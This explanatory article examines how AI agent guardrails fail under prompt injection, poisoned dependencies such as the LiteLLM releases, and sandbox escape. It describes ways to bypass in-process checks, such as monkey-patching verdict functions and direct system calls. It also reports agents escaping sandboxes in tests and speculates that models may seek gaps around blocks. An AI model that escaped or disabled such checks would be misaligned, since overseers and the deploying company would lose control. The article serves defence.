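# Containing a compromised AI agent process: poisoned dependencies, sandbox escape and the disabling of safety checks

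## What is an agent process, and what does it mean to compromise one?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, which works on a task over many steps. Companies use agents to write and test software, manage cloud servers and handle correspondence. An agent runs as an ordinary program under a user's account, where it opens files, holds passwords and sends traffic over the network. The safety checks that developers add are often code inside the same program. How well those checks work depends on what has gone wrong. The model may make a mistake, it may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads, or an attacker's code may be running inside the program.

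### The model, the harness and the tool call

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or contact a server. The program around it, called the harness, builds the model's input (the prompt), runs the tools and holds the credentials. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the developer's own machine. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell (the command line) and a command to list a directory. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model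 produces its final answer.

A tool call is therefore only a request, which the harness can carry out or refuse. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime built on separating the actions a model proposes from those the host program authorises. A guardrail is a check that allows, blocks or alters what an agent says or does, and its natural place is between proposal and execution.

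Codex's prompt includes a message listing the folders the model may write to and when it should ask permission. This message influences the model but cannot block its actions. Codex enforces limits with a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, system calls (requests to the operating system) and network addresses a program can reach. However, Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool, and according to Bolin, tools from other suppliers must enforce their own guardrails.

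### What the parts of a process share

When someone starts a program, the operating system creates a process to run it in. *The Kernel Abstraction*, a chapter from an operating-systems textbook, defines a process as "the execution of an application program with restricted rights". The operating system gives the process memory for its instructions and data, and records which user started it and its privileges, which are the actions the system permits it to take. The kernel, the part of the operating system with full access to the hardware, enforces these limits. A process needs the kernel's permission to read or write the disk or to access another process's memory.

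Privileges belong to the process as a whole. On Linux, the kernel checks a process's user and group identifiers when the process tries to access a file, as the Linux manual page *credentials(7)* explains. A new process inherits copies of these identifiers from the process that started it, and all the threads of a process (the streams of instructions it runs side by side) share one set. So a command that an agent runs through its shell has the same rights over files as the agent, unless something removes those rights.

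Most programs also load software packages that their developers did not write, either directly or through other packages. These packages, called dependencies, share the program's memory and run with its privileges. *The Kernel Abstraction* says that library code shares fate with the application, meaning that a problem in one has the same effect as a problem in the other. The textbook is discussing crashes, but the same reasoning applies to hostile code. *PermRust* (2025) points out that the usual tools for restricting a Linux program, such as SELinux, AppArmor and seccomp, do not distinguish between the program's components and so do not restrict libraries individually. If the rules let an agent contact a cloud provider, every package in the agent's process can contact it too.

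Engineers can divide a program into compartments so that this is no longer true, often by moving a library into its own process. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes this technique. In one of its examples, the video program FFmpeg keeps a decoding library in an untrusted compartment, away from the main code. But someone has to do this work for each program, and the compartments must still exchange data, so a hostile library could attack through that exchange.

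Two processes are separated by a trust boundary, which prevents one part of a system from altering another except through a controlled interface. The *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in May 2026, lists the boundaries that Microsoft intends to repair when researchers find a hole in them. The list includes the kernel boundary and the process boundary, whose stated goal is that an unauthorised process cannot access or tamper with another's code and data. It includes no boundary between an ordinary library and the application that loads it, and Microsoft does not treat a component as a boundary unless it has explicitly named it as one.

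### A coding agent as an example

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on one of its servers, under a single user account. The harness, a Python program, gives the model a shell and holds two secrets: a token with read and write access to the company's source-code repository, and a key to its cloud account. Before carrying out a tool call, the harness passes it to a guardrail library the developers installed, which blocks file deletions and connections to any network host outside an approved list. The guardrail is an in-process check, meaning it runs in the same process as the agent it governs. The agent process is that running process, including its memory and privileges.

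This arrangement is fairly typical. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, note that developers routinely give coding agents a repository, a shell and network access. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes harnesses as commonly running in the same container as the files they work on, alongside the credentials. (A container is a packaged environment with its own view of the file system.) The blogger slavadubrov, in *AI Agent Security in 2026*, shows how a Python program imports NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and calls it like any other package. Some competing products classify text on a supplier's server, but the customer's program still submits the text and acts on the verdict.

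### When the model errs

A developer asks the example agent to clear out old build files. The model picks the wrong directory and proposes a command that would delete the company's test data. No attacker is involved. Jin and colleagues include this kind of event in their list of threats as an over-privileged action, in which the agent modifies files outside the scope the user intended.

The guardrail handles this case well. The harness passes on the call, the library blocks the deletion, and the refusal goes back to the model as the result of its tool call. The model can only propose actions, so a mistaken proposal doesn't change the guardrail's code, which will run again on the next call.

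An error can still get past a check on tool calls, because the check covers only what the calls declare. If the model earlier wrote a script that includes a deletion, the command that starts the script does not show it. Hempel and colleagues make this criticism of defences built into agent frameworks generally. A model that makes a mistake will get through such a gap by accident, but a persistent model that treats the block as an obstacle to its task might look for the gap.

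### When an attacker misleads the model

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content the agent reads, so that the model follows them. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruitment system uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model complies. For the coding agent, the hidden text could be in a bug report or in the documentation for third-party software.

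Prompt injection works because language models do not separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one) from everything in the prompt, whoever wrote it. A database engine can keep commands and data apart, which is how developers learned to prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Because models lack this separation, David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact instead.

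The article's suggested way of thinking about the problem comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff gave the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, permission to write in its home directory so it could collect usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

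Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the rights of whoever ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority on another's behalf in this way. Nobody had broken into the compiler. Its code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when the staff gave it the extra permission. Hardy's remedy was to tie each write to a specific grant of authority, known as a capability. David C doubts that a comparable fix exists for a language model, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, the designer should assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model may be able to use its tools.

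In the example, the guardrail keeps running while the model is misled. If the planted text tells the model to send the cloud key to the attacker's server, the library blocks the connection because the host is unknown. But the repository is on the approved list and the token is valid, so a harmful change to the company's own code passes as ordinary work. Hempel and colleagues describe an injected agent as this kind of deputy, one that stays within its permissions while doing something the user didn't ask for. The damage can spread further if the model can reach the credentials themselves. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the first version of its hosted agent service, in which code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials. An injection only had to convince the model to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the credentials could use them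 to start new, unrestricted sessions.

Sometimes a misled model can also turn off a guardrail without any hostile code. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a formal study of prompt injection, examines an agent that can write its own settings. Withdrawing the agent's approval to run a command achieves nothing by itself, because the agent can restore it. One remedy in the study is to block the agent from writing its settings once it has read anything untrusted, and to turn off automatic approval in case the agent enabled it earlier. The other is to keep the configuration out of the agent's reach from the start. So if the approved-hosts list in the example is a file that the shell can edit, the guardrail is weaker than it looks, even against an attacker who can only write text.

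### When an attacker's code runs in the process

A compromised agent process is one in which an attacker's code runs. For example, if a new release of a minor package in the harness contains hostile code, that code gains the same access as the process once the harness starts and loads the package. It can read the repository token and the cloud key. It can also open network connections directly, without a tool call, and the guardrail won't check them because it checks only the calls that the harness passes to it. The hostile code can even change the guardrail, because the guardrail's instructions and data are in the same memory. All of this can happen without any misbehavior by the model, even before the harness has sent it a prompt.

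This is why making a model more resistant to injection, though worthwhile, does not protect the process. For the same reason, a log showing that the guardrail approved every action proves little afterwards if the attacker's code could reach both the guardrail and the log.

Controls on the other side of a trust boundary can still work after a compromise. The kernel still confines the process to the rights of its user account, unless the attacker can exploit another flaw. The repository host accepts only what the token permits, and the cloud provider accepts only what the key permits. These limits do little to protect the example company, because the token can rewrite its source code and the key gives access to its cloud account. If the developers had issued a token for a single repository and a read-only key, the same compromise would have done much less damage.

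Hempel and colleagues make different assumptions about misled and hostile agents. Their rules for judging whether an action is authorised depend partly on tracing where data came from. They assume that an agent misled by injected instructions does not deliberately disguise the data it handles, even if it fully obeys the attacker. They drop that assumption for a fully adversarial agent, which may attempt any operation and try to deceive the monitor, and guarantee only that every effect on the outside world passes through the monitor first.

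A misled model can lead to a compromise of the agent process. If the model has a shell, it can install a package the attacker chose or run a program it has downloaded. The program starts in a separate process with its own memory, but it runs under the agent's user account. If that account can write to the folder the harness loads its packages from, the program can put hostile code there, and that code may run inside the agent process the next time the harness starts.

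### How hostile code gets in

One way to compromise an agent process is through a poisoned dependency, a package to which an attacker has added hostile code. This happened to LiteLLM, a library that many programs use to call language models. The harness itself loads such a package during normal startup. A sandbox around only the shell tool does not stop the hostile code, because the code never passes through the shell.

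The other is a failed sandbox. Many developers run the model's commands inside a sandbox and keep the harness outside, so that hostile code, such as code in a downloaded repository, cannot reach the harness's credentials. A flaw or careless setting in the sandbox can let that code through to the harness and its secrets. Any effect outside the sandbox that its rules were meant to prevent counts as a sandbox escape, even if the code never enters the agent process.

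A capable agent may escape its sandbox while pursuing its task, without any outside attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models doing this during internal tests in July 2026. Such an agent is not strictly a compromised process, since the commands come from its own model. But it can look for flaws and use stolen credentials much as an intruder would, and a defence that depends on the model behaving well offers little protection against it. Hempel and colleagues therefore treat the model, its tools and every process it starts as a single untrusted unit, and place the monitor outside it.

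## How does a poisoned dependency reach an agent, and what does it gain?

An agent's direct dependencies are the packages its developers choose by name, such as a library for calling language models. Those packages usually need others, called indirect or transitive dependencies, which the installer fetches automatically. The developers may never have heard of these indirect dependencies or the people who maintain them.

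Most packages come from a registry, a public server where maintainers upload releases and installers download them. Python's main registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript's is npm. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts about 700 to 800 new projects a day, and the registry relies on outside researchers to scan packages and report malware. An installer normally takes the newest version of a package unless the developer asks for a particular one. So an attacker who can publish under a trusted package's name reaches all the developers who don't specify a version the next time they install it.

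Hostile code in a package often runs when a program imports the package, loading its code into the program's own process. It can also run during installation, or every time Python starts if the package has installed a startup file. In every case, the code has the full rights of the process that runs it.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to more than a hundred language models from different suppliers. A developer can import it into a harness or run it as a gateway, a separate server that forwards requests to the suppliers and tracks spending. In either role, it handles the keys to the company's model accounts. Cornelißen calls the keys stored in the gateway the most valuable in a company's AI systems (*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, 2026). The library is installed 15 to 20 million times in a typical week, according to PyPI.

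The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. Many software projects run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines, the systems that test and publish new versions. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the Trivy compromise to an automated workflow that an attacker abused on the code-hosting site GitHub. On 19 March, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), a group known as TeamPCP used one of Trivy's service accounts to publish a poisoned release. The group also poisoned 75 of the 76 version tags on the ready-made Trivy step that projects add to their GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label that its owner can move from one piece of code to another, so a project that requested an older version by its tag could also receive the attackers' code.

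LiteLLM's build pipeline ran the Trivy scanner without specifying a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), an account by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes two further weaknesses. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could therefore read credentials it did not need. An agent process has the same problem when a minor package runs in the same environment as the harness's secrets.

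On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They bypassed LiteLLM's release process and didn't change the main branch of its public source code, so a developer who read the code on GitHub before upgrading would have found nothing wrong with it.

Early accounts differed on how the attackers got publishing access. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggested that they might have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) described a full compromise of LiteLLM's author as very likely, because the owner's account had closed the public GitHub discussion of the malware while hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. PyPI's later report, like Dholakia and Jaff, attributes the uploads to an API token, a password for programs, that the Trivy compromise had exposed. The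 attackers may also have controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, but they needed only the token to publish.

### What the malware took

Both releases contained a credential stealer. According to LiteLLM, it targeted environment variables (settings a program receives at startup, often including secrets), SSH keys for logging in to other machines, Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud credentials, database passwords, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to the company. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) also lists cryptocurrency wallets, and FutureSearch found that the malware could spread through Kubernetes clusters.

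The two versions differed in when the hostile code ran. In 1.82.7 the code was in the gateway component and ran only if a program imported it. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, so installing the package was enough, as Willison (2026) pointed out on the day in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*.

Many of the people exposed had never chosen to use LiteLLM. The company warned that agent frameworks, tools for coordinating language models, and MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents through a common protocol) could have brought it in as an indirect dependency. In the example of the software company with a coding agent, the malware could have arrived this way and taken the repository token and the cloud key. The approved-hosts guardrail would not have stopped the malware, because it checks only tool calls.

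LiteLLM describes the malware in the March attack as a credential stealer, and PyPI calls it "credential harvesting malware". Neither reports that it disabled a guardrail. Code running inside a harness could also have altered an in-process check, but the March attack is evidence only of credential theft by a poisoned dependency.

Attackers can also use stolen credentials to poison more packages. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware takes publishing tokens from developers' machines and attackers use those tokens to poison other projects. Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign through Trivy, npm, Aqua's internal GitHub and the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM. Three days later it reached Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. An agent that holds a publishing token is therefore a useful target, even if its owner has little else worth stealing.

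### Discovery and response

A bug in the attackers' malware helped to expose them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the bug made the malware start processes without limit until the machine ran out of memory. FutureSearch made the first report to PyPI. Without the bug, the malware would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

Published figures for how long the two versions were available range from LiteLLM's "about 40 minutes" to Snyk's three hours. PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes is the best one, because PyPI controls the downloads and published a timeline. The first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package a little over an hour later. LiteLLM advised a wider margin, treating any unpinned installation before 16:00 UTC that day as suspect.

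Installers downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times in that period, or roughly 780 times a minute. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 a minute and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of installations were taking whatever version was latest. Fewer organisations must have been affected than there were downloads, because an automated build may reinstall its packages on every run.

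PyPI at first quarantined every version of LiteLLM. By 16:00 UTC, PyPI and the maintainers had deleted the two poisoned releases. The company replaced its publishing keys and maintainer accounts, and hired Google's Mandiant unit to investigate and the security firm Veria Labs to review its code. They found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions. According to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* release notes, the company stopped all releases for a week and rebuilt the pipeline with isolated environments and short-lived credentials. Australian police later charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

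### The October compromise

These changes did not prevent a second compromise seven months later. It began with an experimental platform on which LiteLLM ran its own agents. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), someone at the company accidentally published the platform's master key in a public repository on 27 May. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

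The agents on the platform proposed changes to code on GitHub, so the platform held a GitHub token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions on its permissions. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take the token, which gave them control of all the company's repositories. The attacker then used the build system to collect more tokens, including those of two engineers.

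Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The week of the attack, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, letting any two engineers start and approve one. The attacker redirected the release system to a malicious repository, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang doubt that the stricter rule would have stopped the attacker, who could have used the owner's token to remove it.

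The result was LiteLLM 1.107.0, published on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. It stayed on PyPI for an hour and three quarters, and the poisoned container images stayed up for nearly an hour longer. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the cloud security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. This malware did more than the March version. Besides the usual credentials, it targeted tokens for AI development tools, passwords saved in browsers and the model suppliers' keys in the gateway's database, according to Cornelißen. It also installed a backdoor, which gives an attacker continuing access to the machine.

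Martin reports that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models the accounts could access. Wiz matched this to a known kind of fraud in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

Like 1.82.8, the October malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that did not use LiteLLM. If an agent's shell and harness share one Python installation, a package that the model installs for an unrelated task could therefore reach the harness.

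### Agents that install packages themselves

Packages are not only installed by developers and build pipelines. A coding agent with a shell can also decide to install one, and it often takes the package's name from documentation. Some websites now publish llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models. On software companies' sites, this file often includes installation commands.

In August 2026, researchers at the Israeli startup Pandex reported on the risk from such files when they are out of date. Their sample, as quoted in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), covered 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. They found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer versions of the same guide on these domains. 120 of the files, each on a different site, pointed to at least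 one package or web domain that nobody had registered. Anyone could register such a name and decide what the command would install.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first contact came within an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* puts it at four minutes, and reports that an outsider had already claimed one of the names and was using it for real malware. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026), quoting the news site Ars Technica, reports a few dozen contacts in total. Process records indicated that the installations were started by Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

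Reports differ slightly on the number of files. Tom's Hardware gives 8,565, while Schneier and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* both give 8,265. Tom's Hardware also counts 237 doubtful references, but these include misspelt names and packages that have moved, and one file can contain several.

The experiment shows that agents inside real companies will install a stranger's package because a trusted website's documentation names it. No one had to write a prompt injection. The documentation was accurate when it was written, and the agents were doing what their users wanted.

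The experiment does not show how often this happens. It recorded a few dozen contacts, but nobody knows how many agents read the files and declined to install anything. The test packages stole nothing, so the experiment did not measure what a real attacker could have reached, or whether a sandbox would have contained the damage. Most llms.txt files also seem to have few readers. A study of 137,210 domains by the marketing-data company Ahrefs, cited by the web archive Common Crawl, found that 28 per cent published the file and that 97 per cent of those files received no requests. The large companies in Pandex's sample may well attract more agents than an average site.

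Agents can also get a bad package name without reading any documentation, because language models sometimes invent plausible names. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes this as an established type of attack and extends it to invented web addresses.

An attacker can also use prompt injection to make an agent install a malicious package. Marc David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, relays a report from the company Forever Security, which found a file in a customer's Downloads folder that instructed a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran, but it could not determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

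### Pinned versions and hashes

Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install, so that new releases don't reach users automatically. In March, this protected users of LiteLLM's official container image, which pinned its packages and so never installed the poisoned versions. Pinning only the direct dependencies leaves a gap, because an unpinned indirect dependency can still change.

A version number or tag also depends on someone else continuing to deliver the same file under that name, and the altered Trivy tags show that this can fail. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, reveals such a substitution because any change to the file produces a different hash. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists an application's packages with their versions and hashes so that the installer can reject a file that does not match. For build pipelines, it recommends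 identifying code by the hash of a particular revision instead of by tag.

A hash cannot show whether the original file was safe. A developer who updated the lock file during the two and a half hours in March would have recorded the poisoned release's hash, and the installer would then have accepted the malware every time. Existing pins also don't help when an agent finds the name of a new package on a website, because the developer has no earlier version to compare it with. A company could restrict its agents to packages on a reviewed list, but they would lose some of the independence that makes a coding agent useful.

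### Waiting periods

Another defence is to refuse any release younger than, say, three days. This gives researchers and registry staff time to find malware before it reaches the user. Since PyPI removed the March and October releases within hours, a three-day wait would have kept both out. It would also have blocked Pandex's test packages when the first agents tried to install them.

Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. PyPI therefore advises developers to combine the wait with a scanner that identifies urgent updates, and notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default. An attacker can also outlast the wait by claiming an abandoned package name and leaving a harmless-looking package there for a month. The installer's waiting period does not apply if the agent follows instructions in the documentation to download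 and run a script from a web domain.

It is also unclear how well waiting would work if everyone did it. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and the bug was easy to notice only on machines where the malware ran. With fewer early users, detection would depend more on researchers who scan new releases. They might well find most malware within three days, but the March case is weak evidence for that.

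### Signed provenance

Provenance is a record of where a release came from and which system built it. A digital signature lets users check that nobody has forged the record. PyPI encourages projects to use Trusted Publishers, which give the build system a short-lived token for each release instead of a permanent one. The resulting attestations (signed statements about a release's origin) let users notice when a release did not come through the project's usual process.

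In March, the attackers used a stolen PyPI token to upload files directly. If LiteLLM had already been using Trusted Publishers, its pipeline would have held no permanent token to steal, and a user who checked for an attestation would have found none. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the attack and began signing its container images.

The malicious version in the October attack had a valid signature. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" it. A provenance record can show that a release came from the official system, but by then the attacker controlled that system. In November LiteLLM switched to signing without a stored key, which leaves one less secret to steal. This change would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker did not need to steal the signing key.

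Comparing the published package with the project's public source code might have caught both attacks, because the hostile code came from outside the official repository. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats a mismatch between the two as a warning sign, and LiteLLM used this comparison in March to confirm that its older releases were clean. The method fails if an attacker gets the code into the repository itself, which is possible with an owner's token.

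Developers can also load fewer packages. In May 2026 attackers poisoned more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including the official Python library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's servers directly and never installs or imports the Mistral library. Developers have to write and maintain such code themselves, so this is practical for a few simple functions but not for everything an agent needs.

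### Once the code is running

These measures all act before hostile code runs. A lock file controls what the installer accepts, and a signature helps someone decide whether to trust a file. Neither restricts a package once Python has loaded it into the agent process, where its code can reach both the secrets and the guardrail.

An attacker can still use stolen credentials after the poisoned package is removed. PyPI's quarantine stopped new downloads of LiteLLM but did not protect credentials that had already been stolen, and LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on the machine. In October, the attacker was trying stolen cloud keys less than three hours after PyPI froze the release.

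## Why can a safety check not protect itself from code in the same process?

Once Python has loaded a poisoned package into an agent process, the package's code shares the guardrail's memory and runs with the same permissions. Better rules can make the guardrail harder for a model to get around, but they cannot protect it from tampering by code in the same process.

### Replacing functions in a running program

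A running program keeps its functions and data in memory. When a Python program calls a function by name, Python looks up the name and runs whatever code it refers to at that moment. Other code in the same process can make the name refer to different code. Programmers call this monkey-patching, and they have good uses for it. For example, a test can replace the function that charges a customer's card with one that only pretends to, and performance tools wrap functions to time them.

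Guardrails often attach to an agent in a similar way. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE, which inserts its own code where an agent framework queries the model or runs a tool. The inserted code suspends the tool call, requests a verdict and lets the call continue only if the verdict permits it. This is possible because the program lets one piece of software intercept calls to another's functions. In a Python process, every other package has the same ability and could undo the guardrail's changes.

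Hostile code can alter the check, either by replacing the function that returns the verdict or by changing the rules that this function reads. It can also skip the check by calling a tool's function directly instead of going through the part of the harness that runs the check. Or it can bypass the agent's tools and use a system call to open a file or a network connection. The kernel allows the call if the process has the right to make it, whether or not the check has approved it.

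Going directly to the operating system is the simplest of these, and many attackers will need nothing else. The LiteLLM malware of March 2026 stole credentials without, as far as anyone has reported, disabling any guardrail. Tampering with the check makes more sense for an attacker who wants the agent to keep working normally while it does something its rules forbid, with a log that shows every action as approved.

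Compiled languages such as C and Rust have no convenient equivalent of monkey-patching, and the operating system normally marks a program's compiled instructions as read-only. But a process can usually ask the kernel to make that memory writable. Code in any language can also bypass the guardrail by calling the operating system directly. Loading the guardrail first doesn't help either, because code that loads later can still change what is already in memory.

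### Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to be able to share one computer. James Anderson's 1972 report for the Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a mechanism, now known as a reference monitor, that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. Anderson required that it be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it on every access, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. Researchers still build on this idea, and both FORGE and Agenra (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) check an agent's tool calls with what their designers call a reference monitor.

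An in-process check can come close to being invoked every time a misled model acts, because the model acts only through tool calls and the harness can send each of them to the check. A script that the model writes and then runs is still a gap. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if FORGE has inserted its code at every channel through which a relevant action can reach the outside world. But a package that opens its own network connection uses a channel that the check does not cover.

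A model that can only propose tool calls cannot tamper with the guardrail if the model's tools can't write to the guardrail's settings and program files. Code running in the same process as the guardrail can tamper with it even when those files are protected.

The requirement of smallness applies to the whole trusted computing base, meaning all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security guarantees to hold. In-process checks seem to meet this requirement more easily than the others because the check itself can be short. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists only one direct dependency for the .NET edition of the toolkit, a widely publicised set of guardrails. But if any package in a process can alter the guardrail, the guarantee depends on every package in the process. The trusted computing base then includes the agent framework,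 the library that calls the model and all their indirect dependencies, so it included LiteLLM in every agent process that loaded it. It also changes whenever any of these packages is updated.

Shivakumar and colleagues wrote Agenra's small core in Lean, a language that lets programmers prove properties of a program and have a computer check the proofs. Agenra's designers have proved properties of the core, but the system still depends on a good deal of unproved code around it. Its rules can express tasks such as sending a colleague the public part of a private report, once. For this task, the core checks that the text came from the approved redaction step, that the address came from the company directory and that nobody has used the one permitted attempt. It deducts the attempt before the mail tool runs, so a failed send still counts.

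The proofs cover the core's decisions, but Python code passes each tool call to the core and runs the tool afterwards. Shivakumar and colleagues list this Python code among the parts that users must trust, along with the code that translates the policy and the Lean compiler. They state that the monitor and the path to the tools "must be protected from modification". Their boundary relies on the identity of Python objects, which they say "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". The core will therefore answer correctly whenever the surrounding Python sends it the real call, but hostile code in the same process could skip the check or send the core a different call.

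### What the builders claim

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, checks an agent's tool calls, resource access and messages to other agents against written rules before they take effect. The project's introductory document from that month, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, says that the policy engine and the agents it governs "run in the same Python process", and that this is the trust boundary of every Python-based agent framework, including LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen. It lists hardware memory isolation and operating-system separation among the protections the toolkit does not provide. For production use, Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container.

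Some promotional material suggests more than this. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* invites readers to think of the policy engine as "the kernel for AI agents". In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a technical post on Microsoft's community site, mosiddi (2026) describes four "execution rings" modelled on a processor's privilege levels. Each agent has a trust score from 0 to 1,000, and an agent below 400 may only read data and run in a sandbox. The post compares an agent that attempts an action above its ring to an ordinary program trying to access kernel memory.

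On a real processor, the hardware stops such a program. In the toolkit's in-process form, ordinary code compares a score with a threshold, and other code in the same process could change either number. The April document calls the rings "logical privilege tiers" and says that the processor does not enforce them. The comparison with a kernel is reasonable for a model that tries to call a tool it may not use, but not for a hostile package.

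Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* was more direct in its May 2026 version. It described the toolkit as "application-layer middleware", in contrast to isolation by the kernel or hardware, and assigned escape attempts to a separate layer of containers and network rules. It also described a weakness that involves no attacker. If a developer installed the toolkit but forgot to load any policy files, the toolkit allowed every action, while the dashboard could still show the agent as "governed". If an error occurred while the toolkit was evaluating a policy, however, it refused the action.

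Refusing on error is the right choice, but it covers only failures that the program can detect. A check altered to approve everything produces no error. The permissive default matters more for ordinary mistakes. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists it among several gaps, identified by the security company Periculo, that let an agent run without effective governance. Another is a tool registered under an unexpected name, which a rule that refers to tools by name will miss. Microsoft's remedy for production is a strict mode that denies anything the rules do not explicitly allow.

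The threat model also names four trust boundaries: between people and agents, between one agent and another, between agents and tools, and between agents and the systems that build and publish software. None separates the policy engine from the packages loaded alongside it. The document recommends addressing supply chain compromise with provenance records, signed files, configuration reviews and monitoring for changes. It also mentions a "controlled runtime", which would have to operate outside the process to restrain a package already running in it.

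The toolkit is changing quickly. Rubinlake's September 2026 assessment, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, mentions version 4.1 and still describes the releases as a public preview. Version 4.0 merged 45 Python packages into five, so details from the spring may no longer apply. Rubinlake also cites an independent test whose published results list 15 ways to bypass the toolkit but describe its architecture as sound on paper.

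Running the policy engine inside the agent's process was nonetheless a deliberate choice, which Microsoft has advertised as a convenience. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) offers developers "no sidecars, no proxies". A sidecar is a helper program that runs in its own container next to the main one. The toolkit also supports sidecars, and mosiddi describes a deployment in which the agent and the policy engine run in separate containers and communicate over a local connection. Hostile code in the agent then cannot rewrite the engine's memory, but it may still be able to act without consulting the engine unless something outside the agent process forces its actions through the check.

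FORGE's guarantee depends on a trusted computing base, which consists of the inserted code, the machinery that tracks where data came from and the monitor that evaluates the policy. Its designers exclude any policy that authorises actions capable of compromising these parts, such as changes to the state of the process. Jin and colleagues say that their runtime, Agentao, offers no formal safety guarantees. Their list of threats includes risks from extensions, but their example is a plugin that enables the agent to do more than the user expected, not one that rewrites the runtime.

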